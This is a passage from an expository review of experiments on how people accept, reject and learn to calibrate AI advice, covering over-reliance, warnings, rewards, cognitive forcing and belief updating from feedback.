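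Poulidis and colleagues think that players who were given a move put in less effort and were less prepared for what came next. The best move may instead have led to positions the players did not understand. The extra time they took afterwards is consistent with both explanations.

If the second explanation is right, a weaker move is sometimes better advice than the strongest one. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) therefore chose chess moves using a model of how people play. When help was rare, this worked better than recommending the theoretically best move. As help became more frequent, games moved away from the positions that people normally reach, and the advantage shrank.

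In Poulidis and colleagues' experiment, the recommended moves were almost always right, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention signals help people reject wrong advice. An attention signal doesn't recommend a move, so it gives the player no bad recommendation to follow. It can still appear at an unimportant moment or fail to appear at a critical one, and a player who relies on it may then move too quickly.

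## Why people accept wrong predictions, and what makes them check

People accept wrong predictions because checking takes effort, because some lack the knowledge to see the error, and because a fluent answer can seem more reliable than it is. Accepting an answer is also often sensible if the system is usually right. A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, a reward for accuracy won't help someone who cannot spot the error however hard they look.

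### How often wrong advice prevails

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others.

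People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Both figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the tempting wrong answer without any help. Access to wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with working alone. If the advice affected only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, it lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points.

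Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied questions on which their chatbot's advice was almost always wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the chatbot tended to invent answers about them. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each faced six questions and could always decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table shows the results of the third experiment, with 843 people.

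| | No AI | AI on request | No AI, with payment | AI on request, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

Without payment, the chatbot lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 11%, so some people must have given up answers that they would have got right alone. People were also more confident with AI. Their average confidence in the second experiment was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 without it. The pattern was much the same when the advice appeared automatically, with people declining to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

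People with clinical training also accept wrong predictions. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, with or without an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. The researchers measured how well these ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with having no AI, people did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% would mean that the ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger fall would mean that people were more concerned about the patients who weren't emergencies. These figures are for the two extremes, so they don't show the effect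 of typical predictions.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos, including some errors the researchers had planted. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. In a two-option task, someone who rejects wrong predictions 4.4 times as often as right ones, as these experts did, can improve on the system only if it is less than about 81% accurate.

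Average accuracy can hide a large fall in the number of errors that people catch. When Shi and colleagues showed people three suggested answers, the share of a model's errors that they corrected fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, but overall accuracy fell by less than one point. The model was wrong on about 35 of every 100 questions. People working alone got 13 of those 35 right, and people with suggestions got 7. But people with suggestions also got about 5 more of the other 65 right, which nearly offset the loss.

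The same team tested another form of assistance, in which a model splits a question into smaller tasks, completes those it is confident about and leaves the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but the share of model errors that people corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions about different cultures, the model completed 96% of the smaller tasks, so people mostly reviewed its work. People also became worse at spotting dangerous plans for robots, recognising 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without assistance, 84.9% with this method and 81.2% with suggested answers.

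The assistance may not have caused all of these differences, because Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random.

### Which experiments can separate the causes

An experiment can test whether people are **saving effort** by changing the reward for accuracy while keeping the advice the same. If people catch more errors when the reward is higher, they could have found those errors before but had not tried hard enough. In Marcoccia and colleagues' third experiment, payment raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 11% to 16% and reduced the number of questions on which they requested advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Payment did not change the share of right answers among people without AI. Saving effort therefore explains some of the reliance on the chatbot, but payment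 closed less than a third of the gap between people with and without AI.

Researchers can also observe effort directly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test that records which lines of the source material a reviewer looks up. Unlike a record of final answers alone, this lets researchers distinguish errors the reviewer missed because they never looked from errors they looked at but didn't recognise.

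An experiment can rule out **inability to spot the error** by making the right answer obvious. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the mark was too harsh and should have been 8. For others, only one was correct, so the mark was too lenient and should have been 2. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI system.

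The outcome was the difference between the teacher's own mark and the fair mark. This difference would be 3 points if the teacher left the mark unchanged.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Goulas and colleagues report that the distance was 22% larger when a harsh mark came from the AI, after adjusting for differences such as the teachers' age and experience. The raw averages differ by about 14%. The difference for lenient marks could be due to chance.

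Teachers' marks were far from the fair mark of 8 whatever the label, and the effect of the AI label was small by comparison. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, they moved only about halfway from it to 8. Lack of information can't explain this, since the checklist gave them the answer. They may have given some weight to any existing mark, or thought the exercise deserved something other than the checklist's total.

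The nurse experiment suggests that inability to recognise which predictions are right matters more when there is no checklist. In follow-up analyses, participants did not reliably recognise them, and the researchers concluded that lack of effort was not the cause. *EduPanel*'s experts caught large errors more often than small ones, which also fits this explanation but doesn't by itself rule out lack of effort, because large errors are easier to notice even for someone who is barely trying.

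An experiment that tests the influence of fluency has to change how an answer sounds while keeping its content the same. Steyvers and colleagues came close to this, and found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses a related design, in which some participants converse with an assistant and others see only a short hint. On the final question, the assistant argues against an answer that the participant has already got right, with average confidence of 95%. Comparing the groups could show how much the conversation adds to the bare advice.

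Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the confidence people need to commit to an answer. That is plausible, but every answer their participants saw was fluent, so the experiments don't test it. The researchers acknowledge that people might also trust the AI or feel that having an answer makes a mistake less serious.

### When accepting wrong predictions is reasonable

Someone with a good policy can still accept many wrong predictions. Suppose there are two options, the system is right with probability $a$, and the person would be right alone with probability $p$. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

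$$\frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p)+(1-a)p}.$$

When a person and a system disagree, the system is right more than half the time if it is more accurate than the person. With a 90% accurate system and a person who is right 70% of the time, the system is right in 79% of disagreements. If the person can't tell which disagreements the system has wrong, they should always follow it. They will then get 90 of 100 cases right instead of 70, but they will also accept all 10 of its wrong predictions.

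People should therefore check only if they have some chance of finding the error and finding it is worth the effort. If a check costs $k$ and finds a share $d$ of errors, and catching an error is worth $B$, checking pays if

$$(1-a)\,d\,B > k .$$

Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds half of all errors. With an 80% accurate system, checking saves time on average if each caught error saves more than 20 minutes. At 95% accuracy, each caught error must save more than 80 minutes, and at 99%, more than 400. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a related result by Bastani and Cachon that employers must pay supervisors more to keep them vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

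Researchers can test whether people defer for good reason by varying the system's accuracy, letting people learn it, and comparing their decisions with the best policy. Few experiments with deliberately wrong advice do this. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain their results because the advice was usually wrong, but participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the chatbot could not answer. Three newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but one of the six questions. Someone whose usual chatbot is good at film trivia would have had a reason to trust this one, even though doing so turned out to be a mistake.

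### What deliberately wrong advice cannot show

Researchers plant errors because waiting for enough to occur naturally would take a long time. This is a good way to study how people respond to an error, but it doesn't show how much harm errors do in ordinary use, which also depends on how common they are.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time, but people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people working alone. If the way people responded to right answers and to wrong ones didn't change with the chatbot's accuracy, access would improve the average as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. The experiment is evidence that people often adopt wrong answers, but not that they would do better without the chatbot.

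Planted errors could also make people seem better at checking than they are. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A user who finds that a quarter of a system's scores are wrong has a reason to keep checking, but may stop after seeing 200 right answers in a row. Laboratory studies can therefore overestimate the total harm from wrong predictions while underestimating the chance that a user will miss any particular one.

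*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested the real output of a tool for cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The tool checks whether a case meets the legal requirements and cites the documents it relies on. In 204 paired comparisons, people were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the tool and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The citations may have made errors quick to check, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the tool's conclusions.

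### Rejecting good advice

People can also reject good predictions. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing between it and a human forecaster. Those who saw it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time and a person 70%. Someone who switches to the person after the algorithm's first mistake will then get, on average, 10 more wrong answers in every 100 decisions.

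Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another person. The advice was about things such as a stranger's weight or a song's popularity.

The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues generally did not show people the algorithm's past mistakes. People may start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it too far when they see one fail. The studies also asked for different responses. People choosing between an algorithm and a human forecaster must commit to one, while people adjusting their own estimate after seeing advice can give some weight to both.

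People's general opinion of AI is a poor guide to whether it will influence them. The Greek teachers were sceptical about automated grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for whether it was ethically acceptable. They still deferred more to a harsh mark from an AI than to the same mark from a colleague. The difference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, though the comparisons between groups are uncertain.

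Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect largely to how able teachers thought the grader was. But they also found that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders, whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

### Whether people and AI do better together

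*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Combinations tended to beat both people alone and AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

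These experiments mostly used models that are far out of date, but later work has run into the same difficulty. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of combining a model's answers with people's, using measures of confidence to choose between them. For each combination, they took the rule that did best on the test questions, which should overstate the results. On average, the combinations still scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. A perfect method for choosing between the answers would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, so people and the model did make different mistakes, but the measures of confidence could not identify them well enough.

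The results for default judgments look more encouraging partly because they use an easier standard, comparing people who had the tool with people who did not. Most AI assistance helps by that standard, but the comparison doesn't show whether the people added anything to the tool.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept a prediction. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs on a task where people chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design made people give their own answer first, another made them wait before seeing the advice, and the third made them click to request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those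 who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the designs.

Cognitive forcing may not help people who lack the knowledge to find the error. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which it did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. That trial did not involve advice from today's AI systems, but it is a reason to doubt that thinking longer is enough when the case is difficult. Shi and colleagues also found that spending much more time on a question did not consistently make people more accurate.

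When a design slows people down so they catch more errors, each extra error caught takes more time if the system is more accurate. Suppose the design adds 10 seconds to each of 100 predictions and helps people catch an extra fifth of the errors. If the system is 80% accurate, they catch 4 more errors, at about 4 minutes each. If it is 95% accurate, they catch only 1 more, which takes nearly 17 minutes. The benefit is smaller still if the delay also makes people reject some correct predictions.

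An assistant can reduce this drawback by intervening only when a person seems likely to rely on it too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with members of the public who answered science questions and doctors who made diagnoses. The assistant gave reasons to accept its advice when a user's trust was low, and reasons against the advice when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. Pauses when trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

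These are the best results from several comparisons, so a typical improvement would be smaller. Even with better timing, the method will show trusting users arguments against right answers they are about to accept, because high trust indicates that a person is likely to accept the next prediction, not that the prediction is wrong.

### Rewards for accuracy

Rewards should help most when people could find the error but don't try. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

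| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed after consulting the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot had the right answer | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when it had the wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. Their sensitivity ($d'$ in signal detection theory), which measures how well they told the two apart, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more of both.

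But people also became much better at solving the puzzles without the chatbot. Wrong advice left accuracy 12 points below the unaided level in the group with no reward and 19 points below it in the group with rewards and feedback. The rewards and feedback seem to have made people try harder in general without protecting them from the chatbot's wrong advice. The experiment always combined the two, so it can't show which one helped. Feedback could also have revealed that the chatbot was often wrong, which a reward alone would not do.

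Marcoccia and colleagues, who don't mention any feedback, found smaller effects from payment. Under their rules, answering made money on average only if a person had more than a 50% chance of being right. At the rates in the table, people with AI lost an average of 6 cents per question, while people without it lost half a cent. Both groups would have done better by declining every question. People with AI had far more to gain from admitting they didn't know, but did so only 8% of the time.

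The rewards were small, and larger ones might do more. Professionals usually have other reasons to be accurate, such as having to justify a decision to a colleague or patient. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance on automated aids.

There is only weak evidence that time pressure has the opposite effect of a reward. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, participants consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles with a 30-second limit and 54% without one. They followed 72% of its wrong answers with the limit and 75% without it. Consulting a chatbot also takes time, so the limit made both thinking and asking harder. People in a hurry might rely more on a prediction that appears automatically, because it takes no time to request.

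### Warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested a short warning on 175 university students who classified images of tissue for a fictional disease. Students had the easy task of judging whether each image had more dark cells or more light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 images and got 10 wrong, all with the same mixture of cells. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

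| What students read | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on equally difficult images when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

The warning more than halved the errors caused by wrong advice, with little sign that students rejected more correct advice. The difference between the warned group and the group that read nothing was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. By then, students who had read nothing were following wrong advice more often, while the warned group stayed cautious.

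Vicente and Matute conclude that describing the risk of error works better than describing accuracy. Their results favor the risk description, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. They cite an earlier study by Kim and Song in which people were less likely to accept advice when given either description than when given no information, and the wording made no difference.

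In a second experiment, with 198 people, a more general warning about errors and bias also helped. In a third, with 243 people, those who received AI support after a warning still made more errors than those who classified the images without AI. People already did this task well alone, so removing the advice would have worked better than warning them about it.

Warnings can also do harm if they make people reject advice that is usually right. If a system is 95% accurate, rejecting 5% of its right answers adds almost as many errors as the system makes. Vicente and Matute found little sign of this harm, but their participants could check every recommendation by looking at the image. People who can't check have to rely mostly on their general suspicion.

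A warning also failed to prevent over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. People who know that a system can fail, or even how often, still don't know which predictions to reject. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the AI's true error rate was 17%. Students who had read nothing about its accuracy later estimated 22%, the warned group 27%, and the "80% correct" group 35%. The first group's estimate was the closest, but they had followed the most wrong advice. All the errors occurred on one kind of image, so students warned about that kind would have known where to look.

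## How users learn from experience which predictions to ignore

People who use the same system every day could learn when it tends to be wrong, but they need outcome feedback, which means finding out after a decision whether the prediction was right. In one 2026 study, most people who got feedback after every prediction learned to correct a badly miscalibrated system within 50 predictions. In another study from that year, people got no feedback, and a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them as often as one that had always been right.

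### Correcting a misleading confidence score

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and then immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the animation was no help, and people could succeed only by working out what the confidence scores meant. The AI was right about half the time.

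Each person saw one of four kinds of score, assigned at random, for 50 trials.

| Confidence score | Best rule | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People who saw overconfident scores learned which answers to reject, rather than just becoming more suspicious of all of them. They accepted 62% of wrong answers in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted only 19% of wrong answers but 92% of right ones.

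The reversed score, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn. Of the people shown it, 44% failed to learn, which Li and Steyvers defined as judging no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed.

The task made learning unusually easy. Someone who used the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. A randomly chosen right answer would have a higher standard score than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 99% of the time, compared with 75% to 78% for the internal confidence of the older chatbots that Steyvers and colleagues tested. Errors were also very common, so people had many to learn from.

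### How trust changes after one prediction

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model of how a person translates the AI's stated confidence, $c$, into perceived accuracy, $v$, which is how likely the person thinks the answer is to be right. The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. On this scale, perceived accuracy is a straight line:

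$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The intercept $b$ is baseline trust, and the slope $w$ is confidence sensitivity. Someone with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes every score at face value. Someone with a higher $b$ believes the AI more at every level of confidence. If $w$ is zero, the person ignores the score, and if $w$ is negative, they treat high confidence as a sign of error.

The person then learns the outcome, $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is the difference between the outcome and what the person expected, $\delta = g - v$. It changes both parameters, at a speed set by a learning rate $\alpha$:

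$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A surprising outcome changes beliefs more than an expected one. Sensitivity changes most when the stated confidence is extreme, and not at all when it is 50%.

On average, people began with a baseline trust of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.69. Suppose the AI gives an answer with 80% confidence. Its perceived log-odds are 0.6 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, which is a perceived accuracy of about 83%. The answer turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is −0.83. With a learning rate of 0.18,

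$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.6 - 0.18 \times 0.83 = 0.45, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = 0.69 - 0.18 \times 0.83 \times 1.39 = 0.48.$$

The next answer with 80% confidence has perceived log-odds of 0.45 + 0.48 × 1.39 = 1.12, or about 75%. One error has lowered perceived accuracy by eight points, whereas a right answer would have raised it by only about one. Four right answers in a row at the same confidence would offset the error. This balance is sensible for a score of 80% because a calibrated system gets four such answers right for each one it gets wrong.

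The same error slightly raises the perceived accuracy of an answer with 20% confidence, from 41% to 45%. The person has learned that the scores mean less than they thought, so they now see less difference between high and low scores.

The rate of 0.18 is only illustrative, because Li and Steyvers centred their assumptions on it before fitting the model. The fitted rates varied with the parameter, the outcome and the kind of score. For people who saw overconfident scores, an error changed baseline trust at a rate of 0.46 and sensitivity at 0.05. With these rates, the error in the example still lowers an 80% answer to 75%, but it also lowers a 20% answer from 41% to 34%. This person has correctly learned that the overconfident AI is less accurate than it claims at every level.

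By the end, average baseline trust in that group had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, and sensitivity had risen to almost 3. These values imply that people believed an answer once its stated confidence reached about two-thirds, so they had corrected for most, but not all, of the overconfidence.

In the model, people who learned the task with the reversed score ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, meaning they took high confidence as a sign of a wrong answer. Those who failed ended at 0.01. They had apparently stopped believing that high confidence meant a right answer, but had not come to believe that it meant a wrong one. Ignoring a misleading score is better than following it, but in this task it left people guessing.

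Li and Steyvers attribute the difference to learning rates. After an AI error, sensitivity changed at a rate of 0.50 among people who learned and 0.015 among those who did not. But Li and Steyvers sorted people by how accurate they were late in the study, and people whose judgements changed more will tend to have higher fitted rates, so the rates describe the difference more than they explain it.

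### Learning from conversations, with and without feedback

Every participant in that experiment received feedback, so it can't show what happens without feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues varied feedback in conversations with a chatbot.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, an older model, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

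In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third, with 420 students, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant's answer to it was always wrong. The table shows how often students who had a conversation adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
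|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident and right, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

The assistant's record made no significant difference unless students received feedback. With feedback it mattered a great deal, though unsure students still followed an assistant 61% of the time after seeing it fail four times in a row. The researchers ran the first two experiments at different times, but in the third they randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not and found the same pattern.

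Students who had correctly learned from feedback that the assistant was reliable gave up a right answer 67% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. Students who had an equally reliable assistant but no feedback did so only 38% of the time. Feedback about a system's general reliability helps people decide how much to rely on it, but it can make the next error more persuasive if they have no other way to recognise it.

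Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. A fourth experiment, with adults recruited online and the newer GPT-5, supports this. When people disagreed with the assistant in a first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time. After a perfect record, this rose only to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the gap between 67% and 38% suggests that a good record can also build trust when people are sure of their own answer, because their trust then starts lower.

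In the third experiment, students who received feedback but saw only a short hint adopted a wrong answer 25% of the time when the source had previously been reliable and 6% of the time when it had been unreliable. Conversation was more persuasive overall, but feedback changed reliance on short hints in much the same way as it changed reliance on conversation. People may therefore learn how much to trust an assistant much as they learn what a confidence score means, by tracking how often it is right.

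A good record helped human advisers less than it helped the AI. In the fourth experiment, people adopted the AI's answer to the final question 90% of the time if the AI had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the human advisers, who also had to argue for assigned answers, may have explained even right answers poorly and so got less credit for them.

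Without feedback, people sometimes noticed errors but did not act on them. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, students who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Although they resisted many of the false arguments, they were no more sceptical of the unreliable assistant by the fifth question. In the second experiment, students rated the reliable assistant as wrong less often than the other two, but followed all three about equally.

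Jones and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. The students had only five short conversations and earned nothing for being right, so regular users with more at stake might learn more.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Everyday use often resembles the conditions without feedback. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to spot. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A rejected job application could be due to the chatbot's advice, the applicant's experience or a stronger rival. Some questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

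People's decisions to accept or reject predictions also affect what they learn. Programmers usually never run the suggestions they reject, so someone who distrusts a tool will see little evidence that it has improved. Programmers may also count a suggestion they accepted as a success when the code has a hidden security hole.

When a result depends on several decisions, people can also learn the wrong lesson from it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people who played six rounds of a naval battle game. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to attack with and another recommended how many to keep for defence. Each choice affected what the player could do later, and a game lasted up to seven minutes. Players changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones, but they often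 revised decisions that had little to do with the failure. They also tended to blame one of the two advisers.

The study was small. It shows that people misjudged the causes of failure, but not how much of this was due to the delay, because it had no comparison group that learned the effect of each decision straight away. Players could see a running score, so they had more information than someone who learns only the final result.

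Trust may even rise when feedback stops. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online project where people mark blood vessels in videos of mouse brains as flowing or stalled. The volunteers judged 40 videos with a simulated AI's recommendation and learned the right answer each time. They then judged 40 more with recommendations but no feedback. The AI was right on 75% of the videos in both stages, but its average rating rose from 2.45 to 3.32 out of 5 in the second. Everyone did the stages in the same order, so growing familiarity with the AI could also explain the rise.

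### Rare errors and beliefs that stay put

Users learn little even from prompt feedback if errors are rare. Li and Steyvers' participants saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. With a 95% accurate system, they would have seen two or three on average, and about one person in 13 would have seen none.

Learning which cases to distrust takes longer still. Suppose one case in 20 is of an unusual kind, and a system is right on only 60% of those but 99% of the rest. After 100 predictions, a user will have seen about two errors on the five or so unusual cases and about one error on the others. Three errors are too few to reveal a pattern, even to someone who remembers every case.

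People also seem to revise their beliefs less than the evidence warrants. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. In each of ten trials per task, they decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

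The researchers compared these ratings with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence. If a person starts with a belief $p_0$ that carries as much weight as $S$ earlier observations, and then sees $c$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, the belief should become

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}.$$

Suppose someone starts at 70% with a weight of 10, then sees four right answers and six wrong ones. Their belief should fall to (7 + 4)/20 = 55%. On average, people's beliefs moved in the right direction, but at about half the expected rate, so this person would end at about 62%. The researchers estimated each person's $S$ mostly from what they said they would believe after a single right or wrong answer, so people were slow even compared with their own forecasts.

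Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data behind that average and found that 67.3% of ratings were exactly the same after feedback as before it. When ratings did change, they followed the Bayesian rule closely, at about 95% of the expected rate. The 95% figure somewhat overstates how well people update, because it leaves out every case in which they should have changed a rating and did not.

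People who leave a rating unchanged may still have learned something. They may have changed their mind too little to bother moving the slider, or may think in round numbers. But people whose ratings never changed over all 30 trials ended up with worse estimates than the others. Both groups started about 30 percentage points from the AI's true accuracy. By the end of each task, those who never changed their ratings were still that far off, while the others were off by 21 points. The feedback was just as surprising for both groups, so those who never changed their ratings had as much reason to do so.

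### Assuming that skill in one area means skill in another

In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried some of their belief about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. When their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers treat this as a departure from rational behaviour, but some carry-over is reasonable when the same system does both tasks and its skills might be related. A chatbot may be excellent at grammar but poor at planning a trip, however, so carry-over becomes a problem if people expect its skills to be more closely related than they are.

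*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that users do learn from experience. In the experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the human players. Two-thirds of participants then learned the true scores.

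Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher than themselves, but another person to score only 0.8 points higher. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets and then changed them little, without reaching the true scores. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

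Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to study how people estimated the scores of an AI and of a person on different topics. The method treats an expected score as depending on perceived ability minus perceived difficulty. A model with a separate ability for each topic predicted people's estimates better than one with a single general ability, so people recognised that an AI has strengths and weaknesses. But they expected ability in one topic to go with ability in others much more for an AI than for a person, although the true scores varied across topics in a similar way for both.

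People at first overestimated the less accurate AI systems overall but underestimated them on mathematics and video games. After one round of feedback, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including the two that were already too low. These systems were language models that are now long out of date, so the size of the initial overestimate is weak evidence of people's views today.

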